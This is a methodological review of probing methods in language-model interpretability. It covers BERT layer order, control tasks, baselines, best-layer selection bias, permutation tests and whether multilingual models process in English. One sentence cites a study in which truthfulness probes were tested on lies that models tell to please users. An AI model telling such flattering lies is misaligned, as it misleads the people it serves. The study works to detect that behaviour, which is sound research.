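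Masking a word means that BERT has to predict it from context instead of mainly reproducing it from the input. Information about the word's part of speech, such as that the gap needs a noun, helps with that prediction. Tenney and colleagues probed unmasked input, so their results reveal less about how BERT makes the predictions it was trained to make. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the two settings because they deleted different numbers of directions in each.

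The peak at layer 11 is also weak evidence that BERT tags words there. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers of the unmasked model, probes on later layers could still recover most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points. After deletions in the second half of the network, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. Deleting the information at layer 11 could have the largest effect simply because only one layer remains to restore it.

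This explanation fits the masked model less well. After a deletion at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common tag. The early peak is therefore the better evidence about where part-of-speech information matters. In both settings, the method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it may also remove other information correlated with it.

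### Prompts and pruned heads

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared three methods on five tasks using the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and reads from left to right. One was the mixture probe, a small neural network like the one Tenney and colleagues used. Another was a simpler probe, logistic regression on the last layer.

The third method uses no separate probe. The researchers added the word or phrase being labeled to the end of the sentence and trained GPT-2 to output a symbol for the right label. They trained only a prefix of 20 or 200 vectors placed before the text, leaving the model's existing weights fixed and the new symbols at their random starting values.

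Logistic regression and prompting don't produce mixing weights, so for these methods the researchers removed a third of GPT-2's attention heads, keeping the set that best preserved performance on the task. They then computed the centre of gravity of the 96 remaining heads.

| Readout | What the centre of gravity averages | Order from low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture probe | Mixing weights | Tagging, constituents, semantic roles, entities, coreference |
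| Logistic regression | Surviving heads | Semantic roles, constituents and coreference all below tagging; entities above it |
| Prompting | Surviving heads | Semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities, tagging |

Li and colleagues count the first row as a successful replication, although it reverses the order of semantic roles and entities on Tenney and colleagues' poster. The last row puts tagging at the opposite end of the network.

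Most of this contradiction arises because the methods measure different things. A mixture probe can use whichever layer shows a tag most clearly. The other two methods take their answer from the end of the network, so their results also depend on any heads that keep the tag available until then. With prompting, later heads may also have to move the tag from the word to the position where GPT-2 gives its answer. A tag that a probe could read at layer 2 might therefore depend on heads at layer 10 to reach the output.

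The two methods that count heads measure more similar things, and they agree more than they may appear to in the table. Both put semantic roles, constituents and coreference below tagging. They disagree about whether entities come above or below tagging, and this is closer to a case where the same measurement gives opposite orders. Large differences between tasks are also impossible, because with 12 heads per layer and 96 surviving heads, a centre of gravity has to fall between 4.5 and 8.5.

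Li and colleagues prefer prompting because it learns less of the task by itself. On a GPT-2 with random weights, prompting labelled entities no better than always choosing the most common label (16 percent), while the mixture probe reached 36 percent. On the trained GPT-2, prompting was the most accurate method for all five tasks. This is good evidence that GPT-2 holds the information, but it doesn't show that counting attention heads is the better way to locate it. The researchers themselves recommend using several methods before making a claim about order.

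### The case for the original order

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* says that BERT "represents the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline", and the results about removal and pruning don't contradict that. BERT could make a tag easy to read at layer 3 and still depend on it at layer 11. The results do conflict with a stronger interpretation, in which BERT tags first and parses second.

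In the software that gave the pipeline its name, each stage also passed its output to the next. None of these studies tests whether BERT's layers do the same. Elazar and colleagues came closest, but they checked whether later layers could recover the property they had deleted. A test of the pipeline would delete information about tags from an early layer and check whether probes for dependencies or coreference then fail in later layers.

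As a claim about when information becomes easy to read, the original order has held up fairly well. The same kind of probe gives a similar order in English, in Dutch and in a model with a different design. The 196 rankings weaken the claim less than their number suggests, because they are fewer than 4 percent of the 5,040 possible orders of seven tasks, even though Slobodkin and colleagues could choose the mix of lengths separately for each task. Semantic roles stayed below coreference under every mix. The position of entities among the middle tasks is much less certain, since it changed with the length of the examples and differed between summaries of the results by different people.

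The broad order also seems to extend to newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. An October 2025 version of the paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covers eight linguistic tasks and reports that the hierarchy persists. This is a good test of whether the finding was specific to BERT, but it can't settle whether the models use the information in that order.

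Their detailed results cover two properties of single words in six languages. The lemma is the dictionary form, which *walk* and *walked* share, and inflection is the grammatical form, which *walked* and *jumped* share. Linear probes identified lemmas with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in the first layers and were less accurate in deeper layers. Accuracy fell most steeply in Turkish, from 95 to 25 percent. It declined less when the probes were small neural networks.

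Inflection cannot be clearly assigned to early or late layers. In Li and Subramani's models, linear probes and small neural networks both identified it with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at nearly every depth, apart from somewhat lower scores in Turkish. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, became less accurate with depth. They were also less accurate overall, at 65 to 90 percent, so the decline more likely reflects a poor fit between this classifier and the vectors than a loss of information. An analyst who had used only random forests could have concluded that the models process inflection early.

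## Choosing the probe, its controls and the layer to report

A probing result depends on the classifier as well as on the model, as Li and Subramani showed with random forests. An analyst also has to choose a baseline, a token position and usually one layer to report, and any of these choices can change the conclusion.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. A linear probe separates labels with a flat boundary, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can fit curved ones. The extra capacity helps an MLP find information that a linear probe misses, but it also makes it easier to memorize labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of *walk*, which a probe can learn to label "verb" by recognizing the word, without using any information about its role in the sentence.

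Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and then relabels the whole dataset to match, so that *walk* might be a determiner everywhere. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so any success should come from the probe. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

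selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLPs at similar accuracy. MLPs were more accurate at predicting grammatical links between words, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to regularize MLP probes, but it often failed to make them more selective.

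Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Suppose a probe tags 97 percent of words correctly at layer 2 and 96 percent at layer 8, and scores 75 and 62 percent on the control task. Layer 2 has the higher accuracy, but layer 8 has the higher selectivity, 34 points compared with 22. This happens whenever control accuracy falls by more than task accuracy from the earlier layer to the later one. It could easily happen if word identity becomes harder to read with depth, as lemmas did in Li and Subramani's models, because the control task depends on recognizing the word. Selectivity would then be higher at later layers even if parts of speech were equally easy to read at every layer.

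The choice of control can change which probe looks best. The prompting method that Li and colleagues used on GPT-2 scored 74.5 percent on a control task with random labels, 19.8 points below its score on real tagging. By this measure it was their least selective probe, although their tests on a GPT-2 with random weights suggested the opposite. They question the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. A trained model's vectors identify the current word, and prompting, which runs through the model's own layers, can use them to look up the word's random label.

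### Information and ease of reading

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a controlled baseline but object to using control tasks for it. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy on a control task is therefore to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, and most natural language tasks don't work this way. Subtracting the control score penalizes a probe for being able to memorize, whether or not it did so on the real task.

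Information theory also raises a more general problem. Let Y be a property of the input and H_ℓ all the vectors at layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Y; H_ℓ) measures how much H_ℓ reduces uncertainty about Y. Because the model computes each layer from the one before,

I(Y; H_ℓ+1) ≤ I(Y; H_ℓ)

Each layer is computed from the input, so no layer as a whole can contain more information about the property than the input does. The vector at a single position can gain information, because attention brings it from other positions. Except where this happens, a probe curve that rises with depth shows that the property becomes easier to read. The best available probe gives the closest estimate of how much information is present, so there is no reason to prefer a weak probe for that purpose.

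Researchers usually defend restricted probes on the grounds that they measure how easily a property can be decoded. The restriction is then part of the claim, because a linear probe can predict tags best at layer 8 even if an MLP predicts them best at layer 4.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure ease of reading as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A property that requires a complicated probe or many training examples takes more bits. They report that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

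Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. A probe that uses only position should therefore do equally well with real and shuffled labels.

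The paper scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 real probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

### A baseline that reverses a finding

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes to read spelling from 16 models. One task was to identify a word's last letter from the vector at the end of the prompt. Some prompts asked for the letter, and others only mentioned the word. The researchers then calculated how much of the probe's advantage over a baseline remained without the question:

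share retained = (accuracy without question − baseline) / (accuracy with question − baseline)

When prompts began with three examples, the share was 0.50 against a baseline that always predicts the most common letter. It was −0.01 against a baseline given the word's length and which letters it contains, but not their order. Depending on the baseline, the same activations could therefore support the claim that models keep information about the last letter at that position when nobody asks for it, or the opposite. The stronger baseline is the better choice because a probe can often predict the last letter from the set of letters alone.

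How words are split between training and test sets also matters. In an early run with about 100 words, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the most frequent letter with perfect accuracy, peaking at layer 2. When the test words were all new to the probe, accuracy fell to 0.358, close to the 0.309 baseline of always guessing the most common answer. With a pool of 6,000 words and new test words, accuracy was 0.845 against a baseline of 0.256. The small pool had produced a false positive with one split and a false negative with the other, although Acharya and colleagues note that the runs also differed in the number of examples and the spacing of layers.

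### Regularization, token position and pooling

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones in four models. They trained the probes on textbook-style questions and tested them on questions about other facts, both in textbook style and rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes or casual posts. The register gap is the drop in AUROC from the textbook version to the other three.

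The extra capacity of an MLP helped little, improving AUROC by an average of 0.037 over logistic regression, a linear probe. A difference-of-means probe, which scores each vector along the line from the average incorrect example to the average correct one, did about as well overall but scored 0.07 higher on clinical notes.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the logistic probe's L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, made it depend too much on textbook style. The mathematics points the other way. With penalty strength λ, labels y_i of 0 or 1 and predicted probabilities p_i, the weights of a logistic probe satisfy

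λw = Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i

As λ grows, the weights shrink and, if the classes are balanced, every p_i approaches one half. The sum is then proportional to the difference between the class means. A stronger penalty would therefore make the logistic probe more like the difference-of-means probe, so the original penalty may have been too weak.

The effect of the probe also depends on the token position. Averaging the published scores over the four models gives these register gaps:

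| Probe | Last token of the question | First token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An analyst who used logistic regression at the first answer token would conclude that writing style matters a great deal, while one who used the difference of means would see little effect at either that token or the last question token. The scores for the last question token include rewritten training facts, so they understate the gap on new facts.

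When a text has many tokens, the analyst also has to decide how to combine them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of probe, each trained on the last token, on the average of all tokens, or on each token separately. They chose logistic regression, averaged tokens and layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B because this combination worked best across five kinds of truth, such as empirical and fictional. Using the same settings throughout avoids a new choice for every test, but it slightly favours transfer between those five kinds over transfer to data that played no part in the selection. That advantage is probably too small to explain why most of the probes scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user.

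### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Picking the layer with the highest score inflates that score. Suppose every layer has a true accuracy of 0.75, but each measurement comes out as 0.70 or 0.80 with equal probability. With one layer, the average result is 0.75. With two independent layers, the higher score is 0.80 unless both come out low, so its average is ¾ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.70 = 0.775. For L layers,

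expected best score = 0.80 − 0.10 / 2^L

Deeper models have more chances to get a lucky score, so this bias can make them look better than shallow ones. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ around a true score μ, the formula becomes

expected best score = μ + c_L σ

where c_L is the average of the largest of L draws from a standard normal distribution. If a probe has a true accuracy of 0.75 and the test set has 200 examples, σ is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 0.031.

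| Layers | c_L | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.800 | 0.766 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.813 | 0.770 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.824 | 0.773 |

The last column is usually more realistic. Analysts test every layer on the same examples, so a hard test set lowers all the scores. This shared error doesn't affect which layer scores highest. If the errors in every pair of layers' scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The inflation also shrinks if a few layers are clearly better than the rest, because the others then have little chance of scoring highest.

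### How large the bias is in practice

Reporting the best layer's score introduced little bias in the spelling study by Acharya and colleagues. The best score over 12 layers differed from the score at a layer chosen on other data by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This difference did not grow with model depth, partly because they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. In preliminary runs they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score.

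The bias can be much larger when an analyst searches through more candidates. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared the distances between demographic groups in Mistral-7B's activations with the differences in the groups' real survey answers. For groups defined by age and party, the best of 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey data, which fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 after correction for selection. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

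Comparing a deep model with a single-layer baseline is also unfair, because researchers can choose the best layer only for the model. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how well speech models and simple sound features preserve the acoustic distances between vowels in 15 languages. The median margin between model and baseline was 0.056. They estimate by simulation that choosing the best layer contributes about 0.026 of this, or 46 percent. This estimate is for similarity scores, and trained probes may have different errors.

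They found a reversal when they ran a similar comparison on images:

| Representation | Best layer | Same relative depth for all models | Layer chosen by leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 | 0.561 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

ResNet-50, a trained vision model, beats raw pixels only at its best layer. The prescribed depth may suit a model badly, so the drop at matched depth can't all be attributed to selection bias. CLIP loses 0.183 at matched depth but only 0.088 when leave-one-out selection chooses the layer, so much of its larger loss probably comes from a poor choice of depth.

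The medical study shows how the layer rule can affect a comparison between two effects. Mishra and colleagues calculated the register gap in three ways:

| Layer rule | Register gap |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each model and writing style | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, best on average over all styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, best on textbook questions | 0.160 |

They conclude that writing style matters less than switching to MedMCQA, a different set of exam questions, which lowers AUROC by 0.21. This conclusion holds under all three rules. But they call the MedMCQA drop roughly twice the register gap, and that ratio compares results from different rules. They measured the drop at the layer that was best on textbook questions, and the register gap under that rule is 0.160, so the drop is only 1.3 times as large.

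For another exam set, MMLU-medical, whether the switch or writing style lowers AUROC more depends on the rule for choosing the layer. At the layer that is best on textbook questions, the switch lowers AUROC by 0.12 and writing style lowers it by 0.160. If each test gets its own best layer, the switch lowers it by about 0.11 and writing style by 0.095. The paper compares the three rules only on MedMCQA.

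### Choosing the layer on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another. Acharya and colleagues did this with cross-validation:

1. Divide the words into groups A, B and C, with no word in more than one group.
2. At every layer, train a probe on two groups and test it on the third. Repeat until each group has been the test set.
3. Find the layer with the highest average accuracy on B and C, and record that layer's accuracy on A.
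4. Do the same for B and C, then average the three recorded accuracies.

Some information still leaks between the groups, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge. The probe tested on B was trained on A and C, so the labels in A influence which layer is chosen for A. A fully nested version would choose the layer for A using probes trained and tested only on B and C.

Repeating the selection on different splits also shows whether the location is stable. Robbani did this 200 times for attention heads. One head ranked best 87 times for religion and party, but no head ranked best more than 22 times for race and religion, so naming a single best head in that case would be misleading.

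### Testing the best layer against chance

Held-out selection gives a fairer score, but an analyst may also want to know whether chance alone could produce the best result. A max-statistic permutation test answers this by searching through all the layers in shuffled data too. For a probe, the steps are:

1. Record M, the highest accuracy over all layers.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle at every layer, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues did for Boltz-1. Retrain the probes and record the highest accuracy again.
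3. Repeat this N times and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose highest accuracy is at least M) / (N + 1)

A deeper model gains no advantage from having more layers, because its shuffled data are scored at just as many layers. A low p-value is evidence of a signal somewhere in the network, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring layer is better than its neighbours.

Robbani applied this kind of test to interventions at 32 layers. Each intervention copied activations from a prompt about one demographic group into a prompt about another, then measured whether the model's answer moved towards the first group's real survey answers. If the intervention has no effect, a shift in either direction is equally likely. The test therefore flips the signs of the shifts at random instead of shuffling labels. Each round uses the same flips at every layer and records the largest test statistic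 across layers.

The data covered six types of group, with 12 pairs of groups per type and 20 questions per pair. When the test treated all 240 results for a type as independent, four types had a significant effect at some layer, and the p-value for race and political ideology was 0.0005. But questions about the same pair share the same two identities, so treating their results as independent was a mistake. When Robbani flipped the signs of all the results in a pair together, none of the six types was significant, and the p-value for race and ideology rose to 0.066.

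The strongest effect for race and ideology was at layer 11, which Robbani had already singled out in a separate analysis of the model's activations. Testing that layer alone gave a p-value of 0.002. The search across all 32 layers gave 0.066 for the same effect in the same data, because it had to be corrected for the other 31 layers.

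## Do multilingual models work in English?

Most large language models learn mainly from English text but can answer in many other languages. Researchers have asked whether such a model answers a French question by working in English and then translating the result. To test this, an analyst must choose a readout, a rule for deciding which language its output belongs to, a token position and a set of prompts. These choices interact, and studies that made them differently have disagreed about how much of the processing is in English.

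### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, whose training data were 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. They tested all three model sizes on three kinds of prompt. The translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then ends with *fleur* ("flower") and a blank for its translation. In the copy prompt, the model has to repeat a Chinese word, and in the cloze prompt, it has to supply the word missing from a Chinese sentence. They used the logit lens at the last token to record the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent at each layer.

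Neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and overtook it near the end. When the 70B model translated into Chinese, the English word was more probable from about layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. The pattern was similar for German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B.

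Copying Chinese words was an exception, because Chinese rose as early as English. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13 percent of the Russian ones. Their own test on Estonian counts against this explanation, because Estonian also overtook English early in the copying task even though only one of its 99 words was a single token.

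Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model translates into English. An invented example shows how the logit lens could show English and then Chinese without any translation. Suppose that vectors have two components, one for the concept and one for the output language. The token *flower* is (1, −0.5) and the Chinese token is (0.8, 0.6). A middle layer with the vector (5, 0) represents the concept but no language. The logits are 5 and 4, so English gets 73 percent of the probability the two tokens share. If later layers add 2 to the language component, the logits become 4 and 5.2, and Chinese gets 77 percent.

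To check how much of a vector the lens can detect, Wendler and colleagues compared its direction with those of the tokens. If u_t is token t's row in the unembedding,

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_t) over tokens / average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over pairs of tokens

In the 70B model, E stayed near 20 percent until about layer 70, then rose to 30 percent as Chinese overtook English. Most of the vector therefore had little effect on any token's score while English was ahead. The vector could contain language-neutral content, but the low E doesn't show that it does.

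### Which tokens count as English

A word may have several possible first tokens, so Wendler and colleagues add up their probabilities:

P(language) = Σ P(t), over all tokens t that can begin the answer in that language

For *flower*, this answer-token set includes *f*, *fl* and *flow*. For the Chinese character, it includes the character's own token and the first of the three bytes that encode it. These short tokens make the score less specific, because *f* begins thousands of other words and that byte begins the encoding of 4,096 characters.

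A more serious problem arises when two languages share a token. Let m be the probability of the shared tokens, e that of the tokens found only in the English set, and f that of the tokens found only in the French set. Then

English score = e + m

French score = f + m

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part, but the overlap can still distort the comparison. The French verb *photographier* begins with *photograph*, so nearly every token that can begin it also begins the English word, and f is close to zero. If a model about to write the French word gave *photo* a probability of 0.9, both languages would score at least 0.9, and French could never overtake English.

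Wendler and colleagues removed words that look like their English equivalents. This and a check for translation errors left 56 words in French, 115 in Russian and 139 in Chinese. The French results may therefore not hold for the many French words that look similar to English ones.

Later studies chose other rules:

- Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, added synonyms, such as *magasin* and *boutique* for *shop*, and allowed no token to appear in two sets.
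- Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, fed in the answer one token at a time and multiplied the probabilities at the chosen layer. This distinguishes words that share only a first token, but it penalizes languages that need more tokens per word. Three tokens at 0.5 each score 0.125, while a single token at 0.5 scores 0.5.
- *LinguaMap* (2026) rebuilds whole words from the lens's output and runs a language identifier on them.
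- Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, avoided the problem by testing only Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

### Which words pass through English

Prompts with a single correct word can't show how a model writes ordinary sentences. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models continue open-ended prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they collected the English words that the logit lens decoded across the layers. GPT-4o then graded the closest match from 1 to 5, and they counted a grade of 4 (a close synonym) or higher as routing through English.

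Nouns and verbs often passed through English. In Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B, prepositions and words such as *the* rarely did. The share of words routed through English also varied by model. For Mandarin it was:

| Model | Words routed through English |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Schut and colleagues suggest that multilingual training reduces routing through English, which fits their finding that Aya, a model trained on 23 languages, routes least. They also suggest that larger models route less, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama, which routes more.

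Schut and colleagues' rule is lenient in that it counts a match at any layer, even if the word never leads for long. It may also exaggerate the contrast between kinds of words. French *du* means "of the" and has no one-word English equivalent, so GPT-4o is less likely to find a match for it than for a noun. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in Dutch and English, raise the same problem as shared tokens, so they are reported separately.

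They also steered the models towards topics and found that steering vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the models use a universal concept space. But models are best at English, so English sentences may give a more accurate estimate of a direction that all languages share.

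### Three readouts of the same vectors

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tested how much the answer depends on the readout. The study covered up to 12 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 27 languages. It applied three readouts to the same hidden states: the raw logit lens, a tuned lens trained on equal amounts of text from each language, and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM).

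The GMM doesn't use the vocabulary. At each layer, Bayazit and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution N_a to the vectors from up to 100 texts in each language a. The probability that a new vector h belongs to language a is then

q(a) = N_a(h) / Σ_b N_b(h)

For the lenses, they generated short continuations from the middle layers and gave them to a language identifier, which also produces a probability q(a) for each language. They then computed two main measures:

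dominance = the highest q(a)

pivot rate = the share of prompts where the language with the highest q(a) is not the task's language

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. A vector that scores 0.34 for English and 0.33 for French counts as a pivot away from French just as much as one that scores 0.95 for English. In one analysis, Bayazit and colleagues therefore counted only pivots with a probability of at least 0.6. The pivot rate also depends on the list of candidate languages, and was generally higher with 21 candidates than with 9.

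Their main comparison used 882 exam questions in ten languages, none of them English. The raw logit lens assigned substantially more probability to English than the GMM did, especially in the third quarter of the network. The tuned lens and the GMM both favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the GMM was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. From the same vectors, an analyst could therefore report either a strong English presence in that model's later layers or a lead for the question's language, depending on the readout. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual base model they tested, the logit lens and the GMM agreed more closely, and both gave English little probability.

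The GMM still showed a temporary rise in pivots to English in Aya-23-8B, but in Apertus nearly all pivots went to other languages. The choice of readout also affected conclusions about training. In OLMo-2, the GMM separated languages clearly from the earliest checkpoint, while the logit lens did so only after 20 to 30 percent of training. In Apertus, the results from both methods changed sharply between 20 and 40 percent of training.

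Some conclusions held under both the logit lens and the GMM. Training models to follow instructions produced little systematic shift towards English, and changing the subject of the questions had only modest effects.

### Why no readout can settle the dispute

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding which readout is right. Each readout's design also biases its results.

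If the logit lens is biased towards English tokens, English will appear whatever the model is doing. Wendler and colleagues' test is partly protected against this. A general bias towards English wouldn't explain why the lens picks *flower* over an unrelated English word, although it could lead the lens to pick *flower* over its Chinese equivalent. The exam questions are less protected because any English continuation counts.

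The tuned lens has the opposite problem. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because training it to match the final output would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. If a middle layer represented the English *flower*, for example, the lens could show the Chinese word instead. Bayazit and colleagues likewise suspect that it partly collapses the intermediate evidence onto the final language. Because the training tends to hide English, its absence under the tuned lens is weak evidence against the model working in English, while its presence would be strong evidence for it.

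The GMM learns what vectors look like when the input is in a given language, and those vectors may include traces of the language's script and tokenization. A model could convert a French question into English but retain information that the question was French, and the GMM might then classify its vectors as French. The GMM also has no category for "no language", so it gives even a language-neutral vector language probabilities that add up to 1.

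High dominance under the GMM can also be misleading. Bayazit and colleagues' version treats the components of a vector as independent, so it multiplies the evidence from each one. If 500 components each favour French over English by a factor of only 1.02, the combined factor is about 20,000. The GMM would then give an almost certain result based on many tiny differences, some of which may repeat the same evidence.

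Comparisons with Wendler and colleagues' results are even harder because the token position differs. Wendler and colleagues read the last token before the answer, while the main comparison by Bayazit and colleagues starts from the midpoint of the question. Bayazit and colleagues did read the last token in separate tests with known answers, but they kept words that share a first token with English. This could inflate the English score for languages such as French and Spanish, though not for Chinese or Arabic.

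### Changing the output language

An analyst who intervenes on a vector does not need to assign it a language, because they can observe which language the model then writes. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's vector at one layer from the good run into the bad one and let the model continue. As controls, they copied a vector from a different sentence or an average over many sentences. The copy must be transferring something general, such as the output language, if a control works as well as the matching vector, and content if only the matching vector works.

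In Gemma-3-4B, vectors from runs that translated into English began to switch the output to English at layer 16, and the controls did this just as well. The content of the output began to change at layer 17. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy after copying the matching vector rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while the controls stayed near chance. Vectors from runs with other target languages mostly took effect at much later layers.

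| What the copied vector changes | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches to a specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The last row has the weakest evidence. It comes from two pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian and Swedish, and Ukrainian and Russian. In Gemma, copying switched at most 12 percent of outputs in the first pair and 8 percent in the second. Pairs with different scripts are better evidence for a late onset, since copying switched up to 44 percent of their outputs, mostly from layers 22 to 24.

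Qian and Scherrer then applied the logit lens to Gemma and found mostly the same onsets. In translations from English to Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then jumped to 0.38 at layer 24. In translations from English to Norwegian, the probability of common English words such as *the* started to rise at layer 16 and peaked at 0.47 at layer 22.

The logit lens and the intervention agree on the onset of English if the onset is where the probability of the English words starts to rise, but not if that probability has to reach 0.25, because it was only 0.012 at layer 16. The source text in these prompts was also English, so some of the English words may come from it. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by using French, German and Russian sources.

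In the interventions, information about writing in English takes effect earlier than information about writing in Russian, which supports an English default but not a translation step. Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as a default towards English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, so the default may not be specific to English.

Dumas and colleagues found a different order in Llama-2-7B. They took vectors from a run that translated one word into Italian and copied them into a run that translated another word into Chinese. When they copied the vectors at layers 12 to 16, the model wrote the second run's word in Italian. When they copied them from about layer 16 on, it wrote the first run's word in Italian. The model therefore determined the output language before the concept, whereas Qian and Scherrer found the reverse for most non-English languages. Italian may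 belong to their early group of well-resourced languages, which would reduce the conflict.

In another test, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's vectors over several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt, which improved the translations. If each language had its own representation of the concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture. The result supports a shared representation, although that representation could still lie closer to English.

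### The English claim that survives

From Llama-2's middle layers, the output layer could decode the English word for the right answer more readily than the word in the target language. This held for all three model sizes and several target languages. Zhong and colleagues also found English in the middle layers when they scored whole answers, so the finding holds under that change in scoring too.

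The finding does not extend to all multilingual models. Zhong and colleagues also tested LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. English was almost absent from its middle layers when it copied Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. Japanese was more probable than English in those layers when the model had to produce Chinese, but less probable when it had to produce French. Zhang and colleagues found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, whose training data included a large share of Chinese. All these results come from the logit lens, so the choice of readout can't explain the differences between models.

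Claims about how much of a model's internal processing is in English depend heavily on the readout. For example, the GMM contradicts the claim that English leads in Llama-3.1-8B's later layers. None of these studies directly supports the stronger claim that a model translates a question into English and then translates the answer back. To test it, researchers could remove from the middle layers the information that distinguishes English words from their equivalents in other languages, then check whether the model can still translate from French to Chinese. The translations should fail if English is a necessary step, but most should still be correct if the concepts only lie close to English words.

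## Specification curves and multiverse analysis, and a full application to circuits

Most robustness checks change one analytic choice at a time, so they can miss choices that matter only in combination. In the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, for example, a difference-of-means probe at the last question token showed little effect of writing style. Changing only the probe or only the token position still gave a small effect, but changing both gave one about four times as large. Psychologists developed two closely related methods for running all the combinations, and in 2026 Ajay Mahale applied them to circuits, the parts of a model that explain a behaviour.

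### Listing the specifications

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed two studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had linked fertility to women's religious and political views, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Processing the raw answers required five choices: which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women unsure of their dates. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, who had presumably thought them reasonable.

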